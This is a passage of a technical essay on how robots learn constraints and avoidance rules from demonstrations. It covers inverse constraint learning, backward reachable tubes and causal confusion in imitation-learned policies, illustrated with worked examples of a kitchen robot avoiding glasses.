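The solver's settings may have determined the upper ends of the rings more than the participants' behavior did. Every ring is exactly 1 pixel wide in the solutions with the smallest total (37 − 36, for example), and five of the six are exactly 100 pixels wide in those with the largest. Three people's habits are unlikely to produce such uniform widths, so the solver was probably restricted to widths from 1 to 100 pixels and reached both limits. If so, the paths didn't rule out a ring that ended well beyond 159 pixels.

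Valid and invalid paths narrow opposite ends of the range of possible ban distances. If the rule is only a strict ban, a valid path that comes within 60 pixels of the object shows that the ban is smaller than 60. An invalid path that comes no closer than 40 shows that the ban is at least 40, if this object is what made the path invalid. Angelov and colleagues found the same pattern in their fits, where more valid paths lowered the maximum and more invalid paths raised the minimum. They call it counter-intuitive that finding the largest safe boundary takes more examples of acceptable behaviour. If an owner demonstrates only paths she likes, her demonstrations set no lower limit on the distance.

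The fit can't establish that an object is forbidden, because the rule already assumes a ban. $T_{min}$ is also the same for every object, so a fork would get the same strict radius as a wine glass unless the researcher had used the causal test to drop forks from the rule. Within the ring, the penalty as printed rises with distance, so a point 60 pixels away adds 60 and one 150 pixels away adds 150. We would expect the penalty for a costly object to rise as the robot gets closer.

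### Inferring bans from what the expert passes up

*Inverse constraint learning* needs examples only of acceptable paths. The researcher supplies the reward the expert is pursuing, such as reaching the far corner quickly, and looks for rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but didn't. If the shortest path runs over the glass and the expert never takes it, something on that path is probably forbidden.

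The usual procedure alternates between two steps. A learner finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current bans allow. A classifier then compares the states the learner visits with those the expert visits, and the states only the learner visits become the new bans. A state can include speed and heading as well as position. At first there are no bans, so the learner carries the shaker straight over the glass. The first comparison bans that path, and the learner has to find another.

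*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the resulting ban covers more than the failure the expert wanted to avoid, such as hitting the glass. It covers the *backward reachable tube* $BRT(\mathcal{F})$, the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing, and not just the failure set $\mathcal{F}$, the states in which it has already failed. If failure means touching a tree, a car speeding towards the tree from one metre away is in the tube but not yet in the failure set.

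The first half of the proof shows that demonstrations can't distinguish $\mathcal{F}$ from the tube. An expert who never fails never enters a state from which failure is unavoidable, so avoiding $\mathcal{F}$ means avoiding the tube. Avoiding the tube also means avoiding $\mathcal{F}$, because the tube contains it. The best behaviour is therefore the same whichever set the expert is trying to avoid.

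The second half works out what the classifier learns. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in state $s$, the best possible classifier gives the state a score of

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

A state where the learner spends 10% of its time and the expert 5% scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A state that the learner visits and the expert never does scores infinity, which means it is forbidden. The proof assumes that both get a bonus for varying their actions, so each visits every state open to it at least occasionally. The unconstrained learner then visits every state and the expert visits every state except those in the tube, so the score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

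This requires a perfect solver, a known reward and an expert whose demonstrations cover all the safe states. Qadri and colleagues say this coverage is hard to guarantee but easier with demonstrations of many different tasks. Their tube of "unavoidable" failure also includes states from which the robot would fail only under the worst disturbance allowed, such as the strongest gust of wind. In calmer conditions, an expert might pass through such a state unharmed, and that demonstration would be evidence for classifying the state as allowed.

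The researchers tested the result on a simulated car-like robot with a round obstacle of radius 1 in the middle of its area. The robot drifted forward at 0.6 units per second, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could back away at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it. A less agile version could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could back away at only 0.1. The researchers learned each ban from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The obstacle was the same size for both robots, but the banned region was visibly larger for the less agile one. Both regions resembled the tubes the researchers computed directly from the equations of motion.

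### How the ban depends on the robot

A robot heading straight for a glass at speed $v$, with no room to steer, needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop if it brakes at $a$. With braking at 1 m/s², that is 0.5 m at 1 m/s and 2 m at 2 m/s. An expert driving this robot is never 1 m from the glass and moving towards it at 2 m/s, so inverse constraint learning forbids that state but allows the same position at 1 m/s. Doubling the speed makes the forbidden region extend four times as far from the same glass.

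| Speed | Braking at 0.5 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.125 m |
| 2 m/s | 4 m | 2 m | 0.5 m |

This may hardly matter for a slow arm on a kitchen table, since an arm moving at 0.2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops within 2 cm. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, point out that if a robot can stop at once, the states from which failure is unavoidable are those inside the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that much earlier work used agile robots of this kind, which would explain why the learned constraint appeared to be the obstacle itself.

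"It treats this area as forbidden" describes both the object and the robot, so it can become false when someone replaces the robot. Suppose a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² provided the demonstrations, and its replacement brakes at 4 m/s². From 2 m/s, the first robot needs 2 m to stop and the second needs 0.5 m. The old ban still keeps the new robot 2 m from the glass, though 0.5 m would be enough, so the robot may refuse a route that is safe for it.

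If the replacement robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the outcome depends on how it uses the ban. At 2 m/s and 3 m from the glass, it is outside the old ban but can no longer stop in time. A planner that looks ahead would predict that the robot was about to enter the forbidden region and would start braking at 4 m. A check that tests only whether the present state is forbidden would let the robot continue until it was too late to stop. Qadri and colleagues analyse the look-ahead use and conclude that a ban from a moderately agile robot can make a less agile one avoid states in which it would have been safe, though in this example the planner brakes exactly when it should.

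Leaving speed out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because some experts pass slowly through a spot 1 m from the glass. A ban based only on position therefore has to allow that spot at every speed.

An owner can separate the margin a robot keeps because of the glass from the distance it needs to brake by measuring at two speeds. Suppose the robot always turns back at least 0.6 m from the glass at 1 m/s and at least 2.1 m from it at 2 m/s. If the distance has the form $d_0 + v^2/(2a)$, where $d_0$ is the margin and $v^2/(2a)$ is the braking distance at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the difference of 1.5 m gives $a = 1$ m/s² and $d_0 = 0.1$ m. She can expect a new robot trained to do the same thing to keep the same 0.1 m margin.

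As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose that future work collect demonstrations on robots with different dynamics, learn a ban for each, and keep only the states that every ban forbids. For robots that brake at 1 and 4 m/s², the shared ban at 2 m/s extends 0.5 m from the glass. This is closer to the glass than the slower robot's ban, but it still includes space in front of it, so at least one robot must be very agile for the shared ban to approximate the glass itself.

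### When the expert has other reasons

Inverse constraint learning assumes that any rewarding path the expert doesn't take is forbidden. The demonstrator with the loose sleeve, who swung wide of each glass to keep the sleeve dry, would leave an empty area around every glass, and the method would treat that area as forbidden. Yang and Sibai note that their own method can make this kind of error. It starts from a controller that pursues the goal without regard to safety, and if the expert departs from that controller for a reason other than safety, the learned forbidden area is too large.

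Missing demonstrations have the same effect. In one of Yang and Sibai's simulations, the expert's paths all ran near a round obstacle. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but it also marked the distant parts of the area, where the expert had no reason to go.

They also used learned bans to override dangerous movements. The robot in that simulation, which could stop at once, had no collisions and reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% when the same kind of safety filter learned from the true labels. A simulated quadrotor, which can't stop at once, hit the ground in 9.3% of runs even with the slower and more accurate of their two training procedures, compared with 1.5% with true labels.

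An expert may also avoid a path because of a cost that the researcher left out of the reward, so the procedure can tell a ban from a cost only if the researcher already knows the costs. Suppose again that the penalty is 5 and a detour costs 3. If the reward counts only distance, the direct path past the glass looks 3 points better than the one the expert chose, and the procedure marks it as forbidden. If the reward includes the penalty, the direct path is 2 points worse, so no ban is needed to explain the expert's choice.

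### Counterfactual paths that would have earned more

That limit also applies to a newer method. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a program that never has to try anything dangerous, because it imagines the paths that the expert passed up:

1. Learn from the demonstrations how the robot moves in response to each command.
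2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and make 64 variants by adding random changes to the commands.
3. Predict where each variant would lead and add up its reward, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
4. Keep the variants that would have earned more than the expert's own commands, and train a network to mark them as forbidden.

If the expert's path is the best one available, every variant that earns more reward must break a constraint somewhere. If such a variant broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it and done better, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's path was the best. This proof doesn't show where the variant breaks a constraint.

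"Best" here means best of all permitted paths. The predictions and the estimate of future reward also have to be exact. Zhang and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient and don't expect them to hold exactly in practice. People often don't take the best permitted path. If a demonstrator habitually goes left round a glass when going right would be 10 cm shorter, the route on the right looks forbidden.

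The researchers checked the selected variants against the true constraints in five simulated tasks with walking, hopping and running robots. Between 92% and 100% of the variants broke the constraint at least once. This is encouraging, but some of the tasks made violations likely. In two of them, the robot earned reward for speed and the constraint was a speed limit, so going faster was the obvious way to earn more. For one of these robots, about 74% of the states in a general set of imperfect runs also broke the speed limit, compared with 97% in the selected variants. Checking the variants that earned less reward would show how much the selection contributes.

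Counterfactual paths alone can't define a ban, because they contain no examples of what is allowed. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on these paths, it rejected every recorded movement in that set of imperfect runs, in all five tasks. The full method therefore also uses the expert's own path, by applying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution to a constrained problem. Roughly, if the expert could gain by shifting the path slightly in some direction but doesn't, a constraint must block that direction. A network trained only on this information allowed too much in four of the five tasks.

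With both sources, the network was still stricter than the true constraint in every task. In one, for example, it allowed 53% of the recorded movements instead of 63%. Even so, policies trained with it broke the true constraints in an average of 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the task. An earlier method that also learned from unsafe runs did worse, at 82 to 170, but the lower rates would still be poor for a robot working near wine glasses.

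The researchers also tested the method in four simple mazes, where the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method. For this comparison, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden. Because they set the size of the learned area themselves, the overlap measures how well the method finds the location and shape of the forbidden area, not its size.

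### Separating preferences from bans

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) learn the unknown costs along with the bans. They assume that several people share the same bans but have different preferences. Something may be forbidden if everybody avoids it, but it is a matter of taste if only some people do.

The test world is a small grid with tiles of grass, rock, water and plain ground. One simulated expert prefers grass and the other prefers rock, and neither can enter water. The program receives ten unlabeled paths from each expert, mixed together. It estimates which expert made each path, adjusts its estimate of each expert's preferences to fit, and then decides whether to forbid any tile that neither expert visited.

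Shah and colleagues assume that experts choose better paths more often, rather than always choosing the best one. The probability of a permitted path is proportional to $e^R$, where $R$ is its total reward. Forbidding a tile removes the paths through it, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The program forbids a tile if doing so raises the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths by more than a threshold.

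Suppose three routes to the goal have equal reward and the experts use only the first two. Without a ban, each route has a probability of 1/3. If the program forbids the third, the other two rise to 1/2, and the log-likelihood of each observed path rises by $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Now suppose the third route is allowed but its reward is 2 points lower, and the program has learned this. The experts would then take it only 6% of the time, and forbidding it would gain just 0.07. A threshold of 0.05 would lead the program to forbid the third route in both cases, even though people merely dislike it in the second, while a threshold of 0.5 would lead it to forbid the route in neither. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2 and warn that a low one can make the program treat a disliked tile as forbidden.

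Over 50 sets of demonstrations, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 86.9% of the tiles it marked were forbidden. Many of its mistakes were ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Separating the experts seems to have contributed little to this accuracy. When the program treated them as a single type, the figures were 93.5% and 85.7%, a difference well within the variation between datasets. The program also learned that both experts dislike water, which neither could enter, so its model accounts for the same unvisited tiles as both forbidden and unpleasant.

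The method also requires the number of expert types in advance, and it covers only strict bans. A household with one careful resident offers no contrast between people, so the contrast has to come from within her own demonstrations.

Under the same probability model, long detours are better evidence of a ban than short ones. Suppose she can pass close to the glass, at a penalty of 5, or take a detour that costs 3. She takes the detour 88% of the time, so the probability that she takes it in all ten of ten demonstrations is 0.28. If the glass were forbidden, she would take the detour every time, so ten short detours favour the ban by a factor of less than 4. If the detour costs 8 instead, she takes it only 4.7% of the time unless the glass is forbidden, so a single long detour favours the ban by a factor of 21. A penalty of 12 for passing close to the glass would explain that long detour almost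 as well as a ban does, and ruling it out would require an even longer detour.

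## When an object's features occur together in training

A tester can find out how strongly the robot avoids a glass by lengthening the detour as far as her table allows, but she still won't know which of the glass's features the policy responds to. If the glasses were the only tall objects in the demonstrations and also the only transparent ones, she can't separate height from transparency by studying the demonstrations and has to do it in her own experiments.

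### Where confounding enters

Correlations in the training data don't bias a comparison between two runs of the same trained policy, because by then the policy is a fixed function $\pi$. If $x$ is a scene with a tall glass and $x'$ is the same scene with a shorter but otherwise identical glass, the effect of the extra height is $\pi(x) - \pi(x')$, which contains no training data. The data helped to determine $\pi$, but the tester is investigating the function that resulted. This is why the owner with the shuffled deck of cards could find out whether her robot avoided glasses or the table's edge, even though the two nearly always went together in her kitchen.

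The difficulty also arises when the tester swaps a whole object. Replacing a glass with a fork removes the glass's height, transparency and hollowness together, and adding a glass, as in the tabletop experiment, introduces them together. Such a test can correctly measure the effect of the whole glass, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

Separating the effects of correlated features is even harder with logs than with experiments. Suppose someone estimates the effects of height and transparency from recorded runs in which the two features have a correlation of $r$. The standard error of each estimate is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. With $r = 0.98$, it is about five times as large, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many runs. With $r = 1$, the two effects can't be separated, however many runs are recorded.

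A surrogate trained on the same demonstrations may have learned a different rule than the policy did. If the policy avoids tall things and the surrogate rejects paths near transparent things, they will agree about every glass and plate in the demonstrations, but the surrogate will mispredict how the robot treats an opaque jug. The tester can avoid this by training the surrogate on the policy's responses to jugs, mugs and other objects that separate the features.

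The teacher's reasons may also differ from the policy's rule, as they did for the woman with the loose sleeve. Even if careful tests show that the policy avoids tall objects, the teacher may have been worried about spills and would also have gone around a shallow bowl of soup.

### Separating the features of a glass

Suppose every glass in the training demonstrations is tall, transparent and a vessel (an open container), and nothing else on the table has any of these features. The trained policy avoids glasses but not plates, forks or chopping boards. "Avoid vessels", "avoid transparent things" and "avoid tall things" all predict the same effect for a glass, so a tester can't choose between them by adding and removing glasses. She needs objects that have only one of the three features.

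| Object | Vessel | Transparent | Tall | "Avoid vessels" | "Avoid transparent things" | "Avoid tall things" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Opaque mug | Yes | No | No | Detour | No detour | No detour |
| Transparent plate | No | Yes | No | No detour | Detour | No detour |
| Pepper mill | No | No | Yes | No detour | No detour | Detour |

If the robot makes a detour for the mug but not for the plate or the mill, "avoid vessels" is the only one of these rules that fits. More complicated rules may fit too. With three yes-or-no features there are eight kinds of object, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign a detour or no detour to each kind. The training data cover only two kinds, objects with all three features and objects with none, so 64 rules fit them. Testing the mug, the plate and the mill leaves eight rules.

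If the robot ignores all three of these objects but still goes around glasses, it may avoid an object only when two of the features, or all three, occur together. To find out which, she needs to test it with objects that have exactly two of the features.

| Object | Vessel and transparent | Vessel and tall | Transparent and tall | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bowl | Detour | No detour | No detour | No detour |
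| Opaque jug | No detour | Detour | No detour | No detour |
| Glass candlestick | No detour | No detour | Detour | No detour |

Each column gives the predictions for a policy that avoids only objects with that combination. Once she has tried these objects too, she has covered all eight kinds, and only one rule is left. For example, if the robot goes round the bowl and the jug but not the candlestick, it avoids vessels that are also transparent or tall.

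A tester who compares averages after only the first four objects can wrongly conclude that a feature matters. Suppose the policy avoids only objects that are both transparent and tall. Among the glass, mug, plate and mill, it makes a detour only for the glass. One of the two vessels gets a detour and neither of the other objects does, so being a vessel appears to raise the detour rate by 50 percentage points, although it makes no difference to this policy. Transparency and height also appear to raise it by 50 points each. The error comes from the tester's choice of objects rather than the training data, because these four objects confound the effect of being a vessel with the joint effect of transparency and height.

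If she records distances, she can measure how much transparency and a vessel shape reinforce each other. Suppose the robot's closest distance averages 4 cm from the chopping board, 4 cm from the transparent plate, 5 cm from the mug and 11 cm from the glass bowl. Transparency adds nothing for a flat object but 6 cm for a vessel, so the joint effect is $(11 - 5) - (4 - 4) = 6$ cm.

Real objects differ in more than three features. The mug has a handle, for example, and the pepper mill may be darker than everything else on the table. The tester can change fewer features at once by altering an object instead of replacing it, for instance by slipping a paper sleeve over a glass. If the robot then goes straight, transparency probably matters, but the paper's colour might too, so she should also try paper of another colour and a sleeve of clear plastic. A policy that avoids every vessel she tries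 may only be responding to a round rim, and would then also avoid a napkin ring.

Most of these combinations never appeared in training, so the policy may also respond oddly to one just because it is unfamiliar. The findings apply only to the copy of the policy that she tested. Since 64 rules fit the training data, retraining from different random starting values could produce a policy that follows a different rule.

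### Confounding in trained policies

Robotics researchers often call this problem causal confusion, after the 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues. In one of their tests, they drew the player's previous action on the screen of an Atari video game. A network trained on these images can match the recordings fairly well by copying the displayed action, but when it plays the game itself, it tends to repeat its last action. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on 15 games. Displaying the previous action lowered ordinary behavioural cloning's score in every game, by 1% in Freeway and by 64% in DemonAttack.

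Those networks were small, but large policies trained on varied data have similar problems. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot runs that many groups recorded separately. All three reached for a can of Coke when asked to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different parts of the collection.

Combining datasets can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose a training set joins demonstrations from two kitchens that have no objects and no table positions in common. Even if object and position are independent within each kitchen, they are correlated in the joint data, because a position reveals the kitchen and the kitchen narrows down the object. Xing and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two variables are independent and 1 if each determines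 the other. For two equally large datasets with nothing in common, it is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of four entropies, one for the objects and one for the positions in each kitchen. Entropy measures variety, here in bits. With one object and one position per kitchen, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$. With four equally common objects and four equally common positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and $\bar I = 1/3$.

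The decrease comes entirely from the normalisation. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the position always reveals which kitchen the run came from. Variety within each dataset doesn't remove the correlation on its own, but it may make a shortcut harder to learn. In simulation, Xing and colleagues found that a wider range of camera positions reduced shortcut learning.

Overlap between the datasets can reduce the dependence between features, but the published formula for this case overstates the effect. As printed, it gives $\bar I = 0$ whenever both kitchens contain every object and every position, however rarely. Suppose 90% of the objects in one kitchen are glasses and 90% stand at the edge, and in the other kitchen both figures are 10%. Glasses at the edge then make up $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41$ of the joint data, compared with 0.25 if the features were independent,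 and $\bar I$ is about 0.32. Including a few glasses in the middle of the table is therefore not enough unless the proportions in the two kitchens are also similar.

Adding variety to the training data can make a policy generalize worse if each variation is tied to one task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, the MiniVLA policy's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of task and position fell to zero.

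*CUPID* (2025) describes a test on a real robot arm where the background was the misleading feature. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked above it. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. The researchers then tested the policy only with a white background, slightly varying the number and position of the other books. A policy that relied on the background would pull horizontally in every test, whether or not the arrangement of the books allowed it.

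The stacked book determines which pull is right, but it didn't mislead the policy. Someone who compared the successful runs with the failed ones could still easily blame the book, because the background was white in both groups and the comparison can only reveal differences in the books.

*CUPID* uses influence functions, which estimate how the policy's performance would change if a particular demonstration counted for slightly more or less in training. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also uses them to trace a robot's successes and failures to particular demonstrations. In the bookshelf task, the estimates traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. The researchers used these estimates to filter out half of the demonstrations, then retrained the policy, which succeeded in 84% of runs, more often than the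 original.

Retraining is an experiment on the training data, so the improvement is evidence that the choice of demonstrations contributed to the failures. It is weaker evidence about the background, because the demonstrations the researchers removed may have had other things in common. A more direct test would be to hang a dark cloth behind the same books and run the original policy again.

### Causes that the robot cannot see

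A teacher may also respond to something that the camera doesn't record. Suppose she guides the robot's arm 20 cm round full tumblers and straight past empty ones, but the two look the same on camera. If 60% of the tumblers are full and the network learns by minimising squared error, its best solution is to swing 12 cm round every tumbler. An experiment would correctly show that a tumbler causes a 12 cm detour, but 12 cm is not the teacher's preferred margin for either full or empty tumblers.

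A policy can match its teacher in most demonstrations while responding to a different feature of the object. Suppose the teacher detours around full tumblers but not empty ones. Half the tumblers are full, and she puts a coaster under 90% of the full ones and 10% of the empty ones. A policy that avoids coasters matches her in 90% of the demonstrations, but when a guest puts coasters under tumblers at random, it makes the right choice only half the time. A tester who moves a coaster will see the robot's path change, because the coaster does cause the robot's detour, even though it never caused the teacher's.

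The tester can look for a hidden cause by asking the teacher to repeat a demonstration after someone fills or empties the tumbler. If her path changes consistently while the camera image stays the same, she is responding to something the image doesn't show.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) built this kind of problem into four simulated mazes. In two of them, an ant-like robot has to walk to a goal. The expert can sense which way the robot's body is facing. The learner instead gets a compass reading that depends on both that direction and a wind it can't observe. During training, the reading helps predict the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers into walls. The other two mazes have a human-like robot, hidden tremors and a vibration sensor.

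Their remedy starts from a causal diagram of the task, which an algorithm uses to select inputs that block every non-causal connection between the robot's action and the final outcome. This condition is called the sequential π-backdoor criterion. In the ant mazes, the algorithm keeps the position, joint angles and velocities and drops the compass. The researchers trained four imitation methods with all the inputs and again with only the selected ones. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal after the hidden conditions changed.

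| Maze | Expert | Four methods, all inputs | Four methods, selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 74.1% to 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 7.3% to 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 0% to 5.4% | 0% to 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 0% to 5.0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The difference is clear in the ant mazes. The last row is much less informative because even the expert rarely reached the goal. Tagor and colleagues also compared three of the methods before the hidden conditions changed, and the versions with all the inputs did about as well as the others, sometimes better. The compass was a useful clue while the wind stayed the same. An owner who tests a policy only in the kitchen where it was trained could therefore miss the problem.

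These experiments show how much damage one misleading input can do, but the researchers knew in advance which input it was. Their method needs the diagram to identify that input, and for a policy that takes camera images, somebody would first have to turn the images into variables.

The criterion can't fully solve the tumbler problem either. A tumbler's fullness affects both the teacher's path and the chance of a spill, and no subset of the robot's current inputs blocks that connection. A policy that couldn't see the coasters would depend less on the household's habits, but it would do worse in the teacher's home, where the coasters were a correct cue 90% of the time. The robot needs better information, such as a camera angle that shows the water.

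Earlier observations can sometimes supply information missing from the present image. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers experts who know some of the hidden variables, and learns policies that use the history of a run to recover what the expert knew. If the camera recorded someone pouring water a minute ago, a policy with memory could use that to distinguish the full tumbler from the empty ones, which a policy that uses only the present image can't do.

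### What the remedies repair

A remedy can improve a policy without making it easier to explain. By contrast, testing the mug, the plate and the pepper mill improves the explanation but doesn't change the policy.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried to improve the policy by recording where people looked while they played the games or drove a simulated car. They trained a network on two goals at once:

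$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}.$$

The first term is the error in copying the person's actions. The second is the mismatch between a map of the person's gaze and a map of where in the image the network is most active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the Atari games with the indicator on the screen, training with this loss raised scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary behavioural cloning, compared with 12.8% for the best of three other methods that add a gaze term to the training loss. It often recovered only part of the score lost to the indicator. In Q\*bert, for example, the indicator cut the score from 8,646 to 3,597, and training with gaze raised it to 5,840.

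The method assumes that misleading cues don't affect where the expert looks, which the researchers admit isn't always true. It also distinguishes only between places in the image. A player can look at the game and ignore the indicator, and gaze might have helped with the white background in the bookshelf task. But a teacher who looks at a glass sees its height and transparency together, so gaze wouldn't help the tester choose between them.

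Banayeeanzade and colleagues also offer the network's activity maps as explanations of its decisions. In one driving scene, the map highlights an oncoming bicycle and the cars in the opposite lane, while the map from ordinary behavioural cloning is hard to interpret. But the training rewarded the network for matching its map to a person's gaze, so the resemblance is weak evidence about what determines the action. A tester could check whether the bicycle affects the action by removing it from the image and seeing whether the car still waits.

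In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn which parts of the input a policy should use. Their network turned each image into 153,600 numbers, and at each training step a random mask set about half of them to zero. After training, they ran the policy with different masks, scored each run by how much of the task the robot completed, and used the scores to choose a mask.

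In a simulated task, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. Six more cubes stood on the table during training. Removing them cut an ordinary policy's success rate from 89% to 23%, but the masked policy's rate fell only from 96% to 82%. With a random mask instead of the chosen one, the rate without the extra cubes was 48%, so both the training with masks and the choice of mask seem to have helped. An ordinary policy trained on demonstrations with varying numbers of extra cubes did better than the masked policy, at 91%.

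It isn't clear that confounding caused the original failure. The six cubes never moved or changed colour during training, and something that never varies can't be correlated with anything. The ordinary policy may have handled an unfamiliar scene badly. It still touched the red cube in 87% of runs once the other cubes were gone, so it can't have relied much on them to find it.

The mask is also hard to use as an explanation. It lists which of the 153,600 numbers the policy may use to choose a movement, but a single number can depend on both the red cube and its neighbours. Chen and colleagues argue that a policy can be learned correctly despite this mixing, but the mixing still makes it hard to tell which object the robot is responding to.

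Another approach makes the instruction count for more against the scene. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, modified the vision-language-action model π0.5 to calculate each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The method then takes the part of the first movement that is perpendicular to the second, $v_\perp$, and amplifies it:

$$v = v_{cond} + \gamma\,v_\perp.$$

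It also removes patterns from the network's internal activity that are stronger without the instruction. In tests on a real robot arm, with 100 runs for each of four tasks, average success rose from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar scenes and from 23.5% to 75.8% in altered ones. The altered scenes included some with a checkered background that the policy hadn't seen in training.

This is a large improvement, but the formula may help little with prohibitions. Suppose the arm would move 6 cm towards a mug without an instruction, and "keep away from the mug" reduces this to 2 cm along the same line. The new movement has no component perpendicular to the old one, so $v_\perp$ is zero and the arm still moves 2 cm towards the mug. The simpler formula from Fang and colleagues, with a weight of 1.5, would give $6 + 1.5 \times (2 - 6) = 0$ cm. Comparing the movements with and without the instruction helps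 to explain what the words contribute, but it can't separate the effect of a glass's height from that of its transparency, because the two occur together in the images.

Withholding an input, as Tagor and colleagues did with the compass, rules out the explanation that the policy responds directly to that input. The policy may still respond to something else that the wind affects.

Changing the demonstrations can improve both the policy and the explanation. Xing and colleagues did this by adding demonstrations of a third object. They also altered the existing demonstrations, using an image generator to show each one from the other camera position. This lowered the score for following the wrong cue from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success on unfamiliar pairings from 0.2 to 0.55, but adding the third object had worked better on both measures. In a separate test on a real robot, swapping objects between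 images lowered the wrong-cue score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

Artificial images are reasonable when the developer knows that a feature shouldn't matter, such as camera position. They are riskier for an object's own features. If a developer edits every glass to look opaque and keeps the teacher's detours, the policy will learn to go around opaque vessels, whether or not the teacher wants that. The developer also has to know which features to separate, and Xing and colleagues did not identify the shortcuts that policies trained on large mixed datasets use.

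In the kitchen, the teacher could give a few demonstrations with the mug, the transparent plate and the pepper mill. These would eliminate many of the 64 rules that fitted the original data, both for the policy and for any surrogate trained on the same paths. The tester could also watch whether the teacher herself goes round the mug.

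## Objects and scenes outside the training data

Suppose the kitchen robot learned from demonstrations with tumblers, plates, bowls and cutlery. Its owner puts out a new tumbler with a slightly different shape, and the next day a vase, though no demonstration included one. A researcher also pastes a picture of one of the old tumblers into a photograph of the table, where it casts no shadow and hides half of a plate. All three scenes are new to the policy, but we can conclude different things from its response to each.

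Angelov and colleagues tested the case of the new tumbler. They describe the items in their 20 test scenes as "completely novel objects", but all of them were utensils, plates, bowls or glasses, like the items in the training scenes. The success rates for correcting paths in these scenes are therefore evidence that the classifier can handle a glass it hasn't seen before, but not that it can handle vases, telephones or sleeping cats.

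People are also bad at guessing which changes will reduce a policy's performance. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick things up, using more than 3,000 examples from a motion-planning program. Changing the height of the table cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although the objects had stood in many different positions during training. A person standing close to the table made hardly any difference, even though this had never happened in training.

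### Two surrogates and a vase

Training fits a surrogate to a set of examples. For objects unlike those examples, the surrogate's output depends on its network design and on chance factors in training, such as the network's random initial weights.

Let $h$ be an object's height in centimetres, and let $t$ be 1 if the object is transparent and 0 if it isn't. Suppose every tumbler in the demonstrations is 12 cm tall and transparent, and everything else is 2 cm tall and opaque. Two surrogates predict the probability that a path close to the object is valid:

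$$C_A = \sigma(4 - 0.6h), \qquad C_B = \sigma(2.8 - 6t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

| Object | Height | Transparent | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate or fork | 2 cm | No | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tumbler | 12 cm | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Opaque vase | 25 cm | No | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The surrogates agree exactly on every training scene, and would agree on any held-out scene with the same kinds of object. But if a researcher adds the vase to the table, she will find a large effect with surrogate A and none with surrogate B, even if she runs both experiments perfectly.

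There are many more surrogates like these. For any number $w$, the formula

$$C_w = \sigma\big(2.8 - 0.6w(h-2) - 6(1-w)t\big)$$

gives the same results for plates, forks and tumblers. For the vase, it gives $\sigma(2.8 - 13.8w)$, which can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on $w$. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer one of these values.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained 100 small neural networks on simulated data with two features that had a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on the first. Predictions varied much more from network to network in regions with few examples, such as where one feature was high and the other low.

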